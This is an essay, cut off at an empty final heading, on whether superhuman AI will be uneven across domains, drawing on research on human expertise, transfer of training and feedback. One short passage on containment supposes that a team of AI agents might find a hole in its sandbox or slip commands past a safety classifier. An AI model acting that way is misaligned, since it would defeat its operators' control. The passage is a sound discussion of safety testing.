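# Will superhuman AI be uneven? What research on human expertise and transfer predicts

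## The question and the terms it needs

Current AI systems do expert work on some tasks but fall short on others that a competent person would manage without much thought, a pattern researchers call "jagged intelligence". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick (2026) describes asking Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to rebuild, as a website, a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors in the result, but the first version was "accurate and joyless", and the model didn't notice until he complained. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) has a similar complaint about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted.

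Human ability is uneven across domains. A chess grandmaster is not usually a good chemist, and research on human expertise suggests that years of chess do little to make anyone better at chemistry. It is unclear whether AI systems will follow the same pattern, or whether a system that becomes superhuman in one domain is likely to become superhuman in others. People who think of AI by analogy with human experts will tend to expect unevenness, while those who suspect that a single general ability lies behind most skilled work will tend to expect superhuman ability to spread. Some of this disagreement is real, and some comes from using a few words loosely.

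### Domains, transfer and jaggedness

A *domain* is a field of tasks that share knowledge and methods, such as chess, contract law or organic chemistry. *Superhuman* means better than the best human experts at a stated task, and the task does need stating. A pocket calculator is superhuman at long division. "Superhuman at mathematics" is much vaguer than it sounds, because a domain contains many different tasks. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, wrote in August 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Gowers had not necessarily expected to live to see one of them solved. Even so, Gowers doubted that the models were better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics: they work so much faster than people that, if they were, there would be far more of a flood of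 results. (Gowers expected this judgement to date quickly.)

*Transfer* is the effect of learning one task on performance at another. *Near transfer* occurs between tasks that share most of their content, as when a student who has learned algebra finds calculus easier. *Far transfer* occurs between tasks that share little, as it would if chess lessons raised a child's marks in school mathematics. There is no sharp line between the two. Transfer can also be negative. For the first hour in London, someone with twenty years of practice driving on the right may drive worse than a beginner.

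A system's *capability profile* is its level at each of a set of tasks or abilities. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one overall score, and also publishes separate scores for particular fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores two points lower than Astra overall but 167 for software engineering, so someone who looked only at the overall scores would pick the wrong model for a programming job.

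Profiles also shift with the conditions of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports 62.7% on a partly private set of the games. That test used the foundation's standard harness, the software that surrounds a model during a test, which in this case lets the model carry its own notes forward. A profile therefore describes a model together with its harness, and a weak score may reflect the harness more than the model.

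*Jaggedness* is how unevenly a system's abilities compare with people's from task to task. A system that can prove a new theorem but can't tell that its website is boring is jagged. Epoch's scores alone don't show jaggedness, because you can't tell from them how a person would do. The idea has included this comparison with people from the start. Mollick and several co-authors coined the phrase "jagged frontier" in 2023. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Mollick explains that they wanted a name for work that AI does incredibly well or incredibly badly, in ways that don't closely match human intuitions about difficulty. Their evidence came from management consultants. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

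The word has since spread, and people use it in different ways. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* mostly uses it for inconsistency between similar questions. A model may answer one correctly and then get a nearly identical one wrong with equal confidence, and rewording a question can be enough to change the result. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists further uses, including larger models that do worse than smaller ones on certain benchmarks and models whose accuracy falls when they reason for longer. These effects are all real, but a system could be erratic from one phrasing to the next and still perform, on average, at about the same level relative to people in law, chemistry and chess. That unreliability is a different problem from being superhuman in one domain and mediocre in another.

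### How developers make a language model

Most of the systems in this debate are language models, and much of the argument about transfer concerns how developers train them. A language model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers (OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion). The first stage of training is *pretraining*. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the developers feed the network a stretch of text with the last word missing, and the network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate program then adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. The developers repeat this with web pages, books, transcripts and any other text they can get.

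*Reinforcement learning* follows pretraining. The model tries answers or actions, and the training program adjusts it towards those that score well. Some scores come from workers, who choose the best of several responses. Others come from a computer, which can check whether code passes its tests or whether a final answer is correct. A score of this second kind is a *verifiable reward*. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described training on verifiable rewards as the major new stage of 2025. He noted that models that practise on mathematics and coding puzzles develop strategies that look like reasoning to people, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. In the same review, *2025 LLM Year in Review*, he linked this training to jaggedness, writing that abilities "spike" near domains where a computer can check the answer.

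Pretraining touches almost every domain that people write about, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is limited to domains where checking takes little effort, such as programming but not marriage counselling. A program can check every step of a formal proof, but it can't settle whether a literature course is a pleasure to take. That may be part of the reason Fable got Auden's facts right and the tone wrong, though it's hard to be sure from a single case, and Mollick wonders whether vague instructions were to blame.

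Psychologists make a similar distinction for human learners. In a *high-validity domain*, observable cues reliably predict outcomes, so people can learn skill from feedback. Chess is one, but long-range political forecasting mostly isn't, because the feedback comes years late and luck makes it harder to interpret.

### Transfer, breadth and unevenness

When people say that AI will be "narrow" or "spiky", they may mean any of three things: that skills don't transfer, so training a system in one domain does little for it in others; that the system lacks breadth, so it does well in few domains; or that it is uneven compared with people. It is easy to move from one of these claims to another, but doing so is usually a mistake.

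An AI system can have breadth without any transfer between domains. Suppose a company builds a thousand separate programs, each trained on a single domain such as chess, contract law or organic chemistry. The programs share no data or parameters, so nothing one program learns can affect another. A switchboard sends each question to the right program. If every program beats the best human experts at the tasks in its own domain, the system as a whole is superhuman in a thousand domains. The lack of transfer would show up only in a domain outside the thousand, or perhaps in a job that needs two programs at once, such as a contract dispute over a chemical process.

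Nobody builds leading language models like that, but their pretraining covers so many domains that the example is more relevant than it looks. A model that does well in both law and chemistry may have carried something over from one to the other, or it may just have read a lot about both. We can't tell which from its scores. To show transfer, researchers have to train a system on one task, keep everything else the same, and see whether its performance on another task changes.

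A toy experiment gives some idea of how much coverage alone can affect what a model can do. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Aatish Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. Each solution started from a random scramble. The model solved 99.9% of new random scrambles, and it can't have memorized them all because the puzzle has over ten trillion arrangements. But it failed on a board one move from the solution, and on a board that was already solved, where the right move was to do nothing. The training data had almost no easy boards, because a random scramble has only about a one in three million chance of being within 20 moves of the solution.

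In this case, the model's skill depended on its training data, not on what a person would have found difficult. If large models work similarly, developers could get a broad system by supplying data for every domain they care about, with little help from transfer. Bhatia does not go that far, and a toy model trained only on sliding tiles is weak evidence about a system trained on most of the internet. There is also testimony in favor of transfer. Mollick wrote in April 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, that AI was already performing a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some that nobody had specifically trained it on. That last claim is about transfer, and it needs separate evidence from the claim about breadth.

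A system can also be both broad and uneven. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) as having broader knowledge than any person, but reports that they stumble when they have to treat one another as long-lived peers with separate goals. A system could even be superhuman at everything and still be uneven. The writer Tomas Pueyo has argued for roughly this future, in which AI stays better at some things than at others, but its abilities keep growing while human abilities stay mostly fixed, until even its weakest abilities exceed those of the best people. Mollick isn't convinced, partly because language models don't permanently learn from new tasks as people do. Pueyo may be wrong about what will happen, but his scenario is logically possible, so the fact that AI is jagged doesn't imply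 that there will always be something people do better.

Unevenness also depends on whose abilities we use for comparison. A system that performed like an average fifteen-year-old in every school subject would be even by human standards, but superhuman in none. An ordinary person would look very uneven to a being that found poetry easy and arithmetic nearly impossible.

Mitchell observes that in people, one kind of skill can often predict ability at similar skills, and argues that this fails for AI. But one skill can predict another without transferring to it. People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on arithmetic tests, though no one thinks that learning words teaches arithmetic. When those who do well on one test tend to do well on others, statisticians describe the pattern with a *general factor* that the scores share. AI systems could show a general factor without any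 transfer between domains. A developer with more computing power and data can improve a system at everything at once, so its scores rise together, much as they would if the company with the switchboard upgraded all thousand programs on the same day.

### Why the answer matters

*Containment* means keeping an AI system's actions within the limits its operators have set. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026), a paper by Anthropic staff, describes an experiment in which 1,000 agents running an early version of the model reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with no internet access, and a classifier checked every command before it ran. According to the paper, no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team of agents. Suppose the operators of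 such a team know only how good it is at proofs. If high abilities usually come together, they should assume the team is also very good at finding a hole in the sandbox or slipping a command past the classifier. If abilities are largely separate, a mathematics score is no guide to those skills, and the operators have to test for each dangerous skill directly.

An uneven AI system may be dangerous despite many weaknesses if it has a single *crucial capability*, the researcher Kaj Sotala's term for an ability that could by itself enable great harm. Weaknesses can also disappear rather suddenly. In an earlier attempt at the Fermat proof, Anthropic's agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Moving them to a platform that kept track for them fixed the problem.

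Persuasion raises the same question in a domain where checking is much harder. A proof checker can check every attempt at a proof, but no program can reliably measure whether an argument has permanently changed someone's mind. If superhuman skill needs such feedback and doesn't transfer, systems might far surpass people in mathematics but remain merely good at persuading them. However, developers do train models on which responses people prefer, and those are presumably fairly similar to the responses that persuade them.

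## Why human expertise stays within its domain

Expert skill seems to consist largely of a huge stock of specific knowledge, which isn't much use outside the domain where the expert learned it. Schools long defended teaching Latin and geometry on the grounds that these subjects improved students' reasoning about everything else. Psychologists began testing this idea in earnest around 1900, and most of their findings since then count against it.

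### Identical elements

In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), the American psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth described training six people to judge areas by eye. Each person first guessed the areas of paper rectangles, triangles, circles and irregular figures, with three squares of known size for comparison. They then practised on rectangles alone, checking the true area after every guess, until they were very good at it. Then they retook the original test.

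By the end of practice, their average errors were between 0.4 and 4 square centimetres on the rectangles, and between about 5 and 21 on the triangles, circles and irregular figures. Four of the six people had improved on those other shapes, but two had become worse. Only one person gained more on the unfamiliar shapes than on the test's rectangles. This person had noticed that they tended to guess too low and made a habit of correcting for it, which helps with a circle as much as with a rectangle. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads only through *identical elements* like this one, meaning ideas or habits that both tasks use. They doubted that anyone has a general power of "attention" or "observation" to train, and described the mind as "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations".

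The third part of *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* reports a similar result for reading. Five people practised marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*. When they switched to other pairs of letters, their accuracy improved most for pairs that kept one practised letter (*s* with *p* and *e* with *r*), and only on pages laid out like the practice pages.

These were rough experiments on a handful of people, and Thorndike and Woodworth asked readers not to take individual records too seriously. A bigger problem is that "element" is vague. Almost any two tasks share something, even if it is just sitting still and concentrating, so the theory needs to specify which shared elements matter.

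### Chunks and templates

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters considered about as many moves as weaker players and looked no further ahead. But they could glance at a position for a few seconds and then rebuild it almost perfectly on another board. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. The players had five seconds to look at each position, which came from a real game and had 24 to 26 pieces. On average the master put about 16 pieces back correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon placed the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

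So the master didn't seem to have an unusually good memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that everyone can hold only a few items in mind at once, but the master's items are bigger. A master sees a castled king behind its pawns as one familiar unit, or *chunk*, much as a reader sees a word rather than a row of letters. Five chunks of four or five pieces each cover most of a board. The players' timing gave this some support. They put down pieces that belonged together in quick succession, and a pause of two seconds or more suggested that they were recalling the next chunk.

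*Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) describes how remembering positions makes someone good at chess. When a player looks at the board, the mind runs a series of checks on what is there, each taking about a hundredth of a second, until it reaches a chunk in long-term memory. That chunk is linked to an action, such as a promising move, so the move comes to mind without any search, which is how the theory explains intuition. A master needs between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks, comparable to the vocabulary of a competent English speaker, and takes at least ten years of practice and study to learn them.

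This theory did not easily explain why experts could still recall a position after doing another task, or how they could take in more material, more quickly, than a few small chunks would allow. Gobet and Simon therefore proposed *template theory*, in which chunks that a player often meets grow into larger structures for whole classes of positions. A template has a fixed core and slots for the details that vary. A player who recognises an opening already knows where most of the pawns stand and only has to fill in the rest. In later tests, masters reconstructing positions sometimes placed as many as 15 pieces as a single group, which fits templates better than chunks of four or five. Templates are more abstract than a list of patterns and are connected to plans, but the knowledge they contain is still about chess.

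Chess experts recall randomly placed pieces slightly better than weaker players do, although textbooks reported for two decades that scattering the pieces removes the expert's advantage completely. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) reviewed 13 experiments and found that the strongest group had beaten the weakest in 12. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment, which had three players. Most of the studies had been too small to detect the difference. An extra 400 Elo points, enough to make a player an overwhelming favourite, went with recalling about one more piece in random positions, compared with about five more in positions from real games.

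Chunks can explain this leftover advantage. Even a random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and a master recognizes more of them because he knows more patterns. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found the same advantage in other fields, including music, programming and bridge. Experts recalled scrambled material better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after adjusting for studies that probably went unpublished. Masters might also have slightly better memories in general. Gobet and Simon's computer model reproduces the effect with chunks alone, but the two explanations could both be partly right, since chess players score somewhat above average on memory tests.

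If this account is broadly correct, it explains why expertise transfers poorly. A chess master has spent ten years learning what particular arrangements of pieces mean. Recall suffers even when experimenters mirror a real position, so the patterns seem to be tied to particular squares. Sala and Gobet (2017) argue in *Far Transfer* that experts reach their knowledge by recognising familiar patterns, and that the patterns of a chessboard don't appear in a business negotiation, even though the two may share an abstract principle, such as giving something up now to be better placed later. Skill carries over only partially even between specialisms as close as cardiology and neurology, as Sala and Gobet note in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017).

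*Mathematical expertise* (Meier, Gross and colleagues, 2023) compared 115 experts in mathematics with 109 novices of similar age, gender and education. The experts were better at remembering structured mathematical material and more creative in mathematical tasks. Their general creativity was no higher than the novices', although the abstractness of mathematics might suggest broader benefits.

### Analogies that people miss

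People can fail to use an idea from another domain even when they have just learned it. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed this in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), using a puzzle about a patient with an inoperable tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About one person in ten thinks of this unaided.

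Gick and Holyoak had some people first read a story about a general attacking a fortress. A large force would set off mines on the roads, so the general splits the army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. About three in ten of these readers solved the tumour problem. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, about three-quarters did.

So most people had understood the story well enough to use it, but it hadn't come to mind. A pattern-based theory of expertise would predict this, because soldiers on a road look nothing like rays in a hospital. The readers had seen the story only minutes earlier, in the same experiment, so a lesson learned years ago in another field is presumably even less likely to come to mind. Abstract ideas can still cross between domains, and here they did so quite easily once someone pointed out the connection. In later work,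 Gick and Holyoak found that people who compared two stories with the same structure were more likely to see the connection for themselves.

### What happens when researchers train people

Supporters of chess lessons and brain-training programs think instead that demanding practice strengthens general abilities, such as *working memory* (the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a short time), and that these abilities then help with everything else. If so, chess practice could help with mathematics even though the two look different.

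The results of such studies depend heavily on the comparison group. A *passive* control group carries on as normal, while an *active* one does some other engaging activity, so its members also get novelty, attention and a reason to expect improvement. Only a comparison with an active group can separate the effect of chess from that of taking part in something new.

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) summarises three meta-analyses of studies on children and young adolescents. Effects are in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.1 would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Chess instruction had an overall effect of 0.34 on other abilities, with 0.38 for mathematics and 0.25 for literacy. Music lessons had an effect of 0.16 and working-memory training 0.12. The effects of music and working-memory training were smaller in studies with active control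 groups, which did a different activity, than in those with passive ones. The effect of music fell from 0.25 to 0.03, and that of working-memory training from 0.18 to 0.05. Only one chess study had an active control group, and it found an effect of 0.10.

Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks even when compared with active control groups. The effect size was 0.44, close to the 0.46 found with passive groups. This near transfer seems to be real, although people may just be learning tricks for a certain type of test rather than gaining memory capacity.

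*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) is a second-order meta-analysis, which pools meta-analyses instead of single studies. It covers 1,555 effects from 332 samples, with 21,968 participants, including adults and older people. The types of training include chess, music, working memory, video games and "exergames", which combine mental training with physical exercise. The analysis also corrects for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. Small studies need a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if journals favour significant results, the small studies they print will show suspiciously large effects. The main correction fits a line relating studies' results to their precision, then uses it to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find.

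| Average effect, in standard deviations | All studies | All studies, bias corrected | Active controls only | Active controls, bias corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near transfer, from working-memory training to memory tasks | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Far transfer from working-memory training | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Far transfer from all the programmes | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

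Near transfer gets smaller but doesn't disappear, while far transfer drops to zero. The far-transfer results also varied across programmes and age groups by no more than would be expected by chance, so there is no sign that music training produces far transfer when video games don't.

The correction involved some judgement. Where the main test found no clear positive effect, the team usually chose the estimate closest to zero, which biases the result towards "no effect". This matters little, because the average with active controls was only 0.04 before any correction. There is less evidence on chess alone, where only three samples had active control groups.

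Sala and Gobet had tried to fill that gap themselves. In the larger of their two experiments on chess instruction, 233 pupils from eight Italian schools took a six-question mathematics test before and after the course. Some had 25 hours of chess lessons, some 25 hours of checkers, and the rest only their normal classes. After adjustment for age and earlier scores, the chess group averaged 1.64 out of 6, the checkers group 1.75 and the others 1.83. These differences were well within what chance could produce. But Sala and Gobet did not assign classes to the groups at random, and a test on which most children got fewer than two questions right could easily miss a small gain.

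A much larger British trial did assign classes at random. In the trial, 1,965 pupils had a year of chess lessons and 1,900 did not, and the two groups did equally well in public examinations in mathematics, science and literacy. The control group was given no alternative activity, but that would normally make chess look better. A more serious limitation is that the pupils took the examinations a year after the lessons ended, so a short-lived benefit could have faded by then.

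### Why experts are still more intelligent on average

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability, according to Sala and Gobet. That would put the average player ahead of roughly 69 percent of non-players. Stronger players also tend to score higher than weaker ones. The correlation between chess skill and *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, is about 0.24.

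Selection can explain this without any transfer. Children who learn quickly are more likely to enjoy chess, win games and keep playing, while many of the others give up. Basketball players are tall for much the same reason. Thorndike and Woodworth warned in 1901 that two abilities may go together because people were born with a capacity for both.

However, the training experiments last for weeks or months, and nobody becomes an expert in 25 hours. They can't rule out that ten years of chess would have effects that one school year doesn't. Very long and broad training may well be different, since years of schooling do seem to raise intelligence scores modestly. Twin studies can cover longer periods. In 2016 Miriam Mosing and colleagues compared identical twins in Sweden who had practised music for different lengths of time. Across the whole sample, people who practised more had slightly higher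 IQs, but within a pair, the twin who had practised more did not have a higher IQ. We would expect this if genes and upbringing, rather than practice, explain the link.

Selection also helps explain why some people excel in several domains. Sala and colleagues suggest that such people learn each domain faster than others would, without carrying much from one to the next. If that's right, a grandmaster is usually a poor chemist mainly because learning chemistry takes years, and the grandmaster spent those years on chess. Nothing in the research suggests that being good at chess makes people worse at chemistry. Because human intelligence has a general factor, a randomly chosen grandmaster would probably make a better chemistry student than a randomly chosen adult.

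### Objections to the null result

Many cognitive training researchers don't accept that far transfer is absent. In 2019, 48 of them, led by C. Shawn Green, argued that every programme is different and that studies with such varied methods are hard to compare or combine. Gobet and Sala reply in *Cognitive training* that they have tested this hypothesis. If some programmes worked and others didn't, the programmes' results would differ by more than chance would explain, and they don't.

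Another criticism draws on a 2020 analysis by Jacky Au and colleagues, which found no meaningful difference between active and passive control groups. That would undermine the main reason for discounting the positive studies. Gobet and Sala answer that the analysis counted some studies more than once, left out everything after 2016, and mixed near transfer with far transfer. They also think critics count too many control groups as "active". A laboratory in Padua has repeatedly reported medium to large benefits from one kind of working-memory training in older adults, but its control groups often just filled in questionnaires about their lives. When other researchers compared the same training with a demanding visual search task, they found small near transfer and no far transfer.

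The idea that training helps only some people is harder to dismiss. Gobet and Sala argue that if the average effect is zero and some people gain, others must be losing, and it would be strange for memory exercises to harm anyone's mind. This argument holds only if the average is exactly zero. If training gave a fifth of people a gain of 0.2 and did nothing for the rest, the average would be 0.04, which is what the studies with active controls show before correction for publication bias. There's no good evidence that such a group exists, but the averages can't exclude a small one. They do rule out the large, general benefits that first made people interested in brain training.

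An older objection is that these programmes train the wrong thing. In 1908 the psychologist Charles Judd described an experiment in which boys threw darts at a target under water. Light bends at the surface, so the target isn't quite where it appears. One group first learned about refraction and the other only practised. The groups did about equally well with the target 12 inches down, but when Judd moved it to 4 inches, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly while the others kept missing. Understanding the principle seemed to help the boys adapt to the new depth in a way that practice alone did not.

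Thorndike could have replied that the principle was itself an element that both tasks shared, like the habit of correcting for low guesses. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because we can find a shared element after almost any successful transfer. Judd also tested transfer between two very similar tasks, throwing darts at a target at one depth and then at another. His result is a good argument for explaining things to students, but it is only weak evidence that learning physics would help with a subject like law.

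Most work on *adaptive expertise*, a term from the Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki, also describes flexibility within a domain. They distinguished routine experts, who are fast and accurate at familiar tasks, from adaptive experts, who understand why their methods work and can change them when conditions change. For example, a cook who knows what eggs do in a recipe can make it without them. This kind of understanding can help experts with quite unfamiliar problems at the edges of their domain.

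Expertise might help people learn other subjects faster, and most of these studies would not detect it. In 1999 the education researchers John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued that tests of transfer usually miss this benefit because they measure what people can do straight away, with no help and no chance to learn. Thorndike and Woodworth had also mentioned this possibility, and said that their own experiments didn't test it. Gobet and Sala think the null results refute theories of "learning to learn", because such theories also predict better scores on general tests. But the studies they pooled measured performance immediately after training. To test whether chess helps people learn chemistry faster, researchers would have to teach chemistry to people who had trained in chess and measure how quickly they learned it.

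## The case that superhuman ability will be sharply uneven

Many people who expect AI to be uneven think that machines, like chess masters, have to acquire the knowledge for each domain separately. They expect a system to get much further in domains where it can practise and find out whether it was right.

### A mass of details

The economist Robin Hanson argued for the importance of specific knowledge in a 2008 blog debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They disagreed about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world within weeks. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into thinking could make a system better at almost everything. Hanson doubted that many such insights remained to be found.

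Hanson distinguished a system's *architecture*, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its *content*, the many small parts that developers can add one at a time. Content includes facts, but he mainly meant whatever helps a mind focus its attention well, such as knowing which patterns to look for. In a 2010 post he compared minds to cities. Nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to suddenly produce a city far better than New York, because a good city depends on getting many details right. Hanson thought minds were much the same, so he expected AI to improve mainly by accumulating content.

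At the time, Hanson admired Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team coded common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had previously built Eurisko, a program that could revise its own rules but eventually ran out of useful revisions. Lenat had concluded that programs learn slowly because they have so little knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained no knowledge of the real world and only shuffled labels that meant something to people. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his 2011 summary of his position, Hanson admitted that Cyc still didn't learn fast and suggested that it might have too little content or the wrong kind.

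Hanson's general point has held up better than Cyc. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review, concludes that his predictions probably did a little better than Yudkowsky's, although readers disputed many of the verdicts. One reader thought Hanson was right about human content, since the most useful systems relied heavily on imitating human experts. Another objected that Hanson expected different skills to need their own engineering, which implies that modern neural networks shouldn't have worked at all. Both seem partly right. Language models depend on an enormous amount of human knowledge, but nobody had to code it by hand, because pretraining collects it for thousands of domains at once with one fairly simple procedure.

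Hanson still holds his broader view. The research group AI Impacts reports that he thinks the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he wrote that technologies that broadly improve abilities are quite rare. Pretraining looks like one of these rare technologies.

This weakens the inference that ability will be uneven because it depends on content, since a system can acquire knowledge of many domains at once. Hanson himself expected future superintelligences to have broad abilities, built from vast content and computing power. His argument still predicts gaps where people have never written the details down, such as the noise a particular machine makes before it fails, or the small changes an experienced nurse notices when a patient is getting worse.

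### Specialists and generalists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence, often the model for "general" intelligence, only looks general because people judge generality by the tasks that people can do. Programs that are not especially hard to write play chess far better than Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player in history. Evolution equipped people for tasks that mattered to survival, like walking and recognising objects, which feel easier than chess but are harder to program.

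Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible tasks. That is true, but almost all possible tasks are of no interest to anyone, and a system could be unable to do those and still do everything people care about.

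Their case for specialised AI relies partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. They add that a system with finite resources will do better at a task if it doesn't also have to use them for unrelated tasks. When a network learns several tasks together, a change that improves one can also make another worse. Their main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, which was built to predict the shapes of proteins. They doubt that an AI that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry would match a specialist at either task, unless it had separate specialised parts.

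The theorem proves less than it seems to because it averages over all possible problems, including those with no pattern to learn. The tasks people care about share a good deal of structure, such as language, arithmetic, and cause and effect, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when they share structure. More importantly, they compare a general AI with specialist AIs, not with human experts. A general system could be worse than dedicated programs at both chess and protein folding but still beat every person at both.

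They propose that AI research aim for a system that can quickly learn to exceed people at any task people can do. Such a system's unevenness at any moment would mostly reflect what someone had chosen to train it on.

Some sceptics of AI catastrophe also argue that training removes the faults that lower a system's score but puts no pressure on the others. They mention Bobby Fischer, whose belief in conspiracy theories did not harm his chess. An AI could likewise be brilliant at its main job and have odd, serious faults elsewhere. How likely this is depends on how many kinds of fault affect the training score.

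### Where experience makes people experts

Many people do a job for decades without becoming much better at it than a beginner. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala reviews research on why this happens and applies it to AI.

He begins with James Shanteau's 1992 list of professions whose level of performance researchers broadly agreed on. Performance was good among physicists, mathematicians, astronomers, accountants, chess masters, test pilots, weather forecasters, insurance analysts, photo interpreters, and people who judge livestock, soil or grain. It was poor among psychiatrists, clinical psychologists, counsellors, behavioural researchers, court judges, parole officers, intelligence analysts, stockbrokers, astrologers, polygraph examiners, and people who select staff or students.

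Shanteau thought that feedback explained much of the difference. A weather forecaster repeats the same task, using the same criteria, and soon learns whether each forecast was right. An intelligence analyst may face a new kind of problem every time and never find out the answer, so twenty years of the work may teach the analyst very little.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to a similar conclusion in 2009, although Kahneman was known for research on how easily people's judgement goes wrong and Klein studied experts whose intuition was impressive. One of Klein's cases was a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was too hot for a small fire, and it was strangely quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and then the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He at first put his decision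 down to extrasensory perception. Klein thought the lieutenant had seen enough ordinary kitchen fires to sense that this one was different.

Kahneman and Klein agreed that intuition like this deserves trust only when the domain has high validity and the expert has had long practice in it with quick, unambiguous feedback. They thought medicine and firefighting had fairly high validity, and that the future prices of individual shares and long-term political events had almost none. People can still develop skill in domains that involve luck. In poker, the best move often loses, but it improves a player's chances reliably enough for people to learn it.

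In 2014 Brooke Macnamara and colleagues pooled studies of practice and found that practice contributed more to performance in more predictable activities. This fits the theory, but it is a correlation across very different activities, and chess and sport may differ from professional work in ways other than predictability, such as how easily researchers can measure success.

Poor feedback can be fixed, but poor validity can't. If useful cues exist and nobody records the outcomes, someone could start recording them. But if nothing observable predicts a share's price, more practice won't help a person or a machine predict it.

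### What Sotala concluded about AI

Sotala argued that a machine, like a human expert, can't calculate every possibility in the real world. It has to learn which features of a situation matter and what they predict, so it also needs regularities to learn from. Some writers had gone further, arguing that the world's unpredictability would keep AI from getting very far ahead of people. Small errors in a forecast grow with time, so looking further ahead may require exponentially more data and computing power.

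Sotala accepted these limits but saw no reason to think that people were close to them. His main evidence was the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest in which volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile launch before a certain date. The best volunteers, the "superforecasters", predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants did 100 days ahead. Most had no special expertise in the subjects, and at least some spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts. According to a newspaper columnist's source, they also did about 30 percent better than intelligence analysts with access to secret data, but the intelligence agencies never confirmed this figure.

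If people can improve that much by thinking more carefully, a machine might improve further. Klein estimated that people can handle about three causal factors when they mentally simulate a situation, while computer models can include thousands of variables. Sotala concluded that AI could substantially surpass human intelligence, and that we can't rule out this happening fairly quickly. He used the research on expertise to develop a theory of what AI would need in order to learn, but he didn't conclude from it that AI would stay narrow.

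He also suggested that reinforcement learning might eventually produce superhuman mathematical intuition if given a large library of worked proofs and problem-solving methods. Nine years later, language models were solving famous open problems in mathematics, a field whose experts Shanteau lists as good performers.

### Practice that a computer can score

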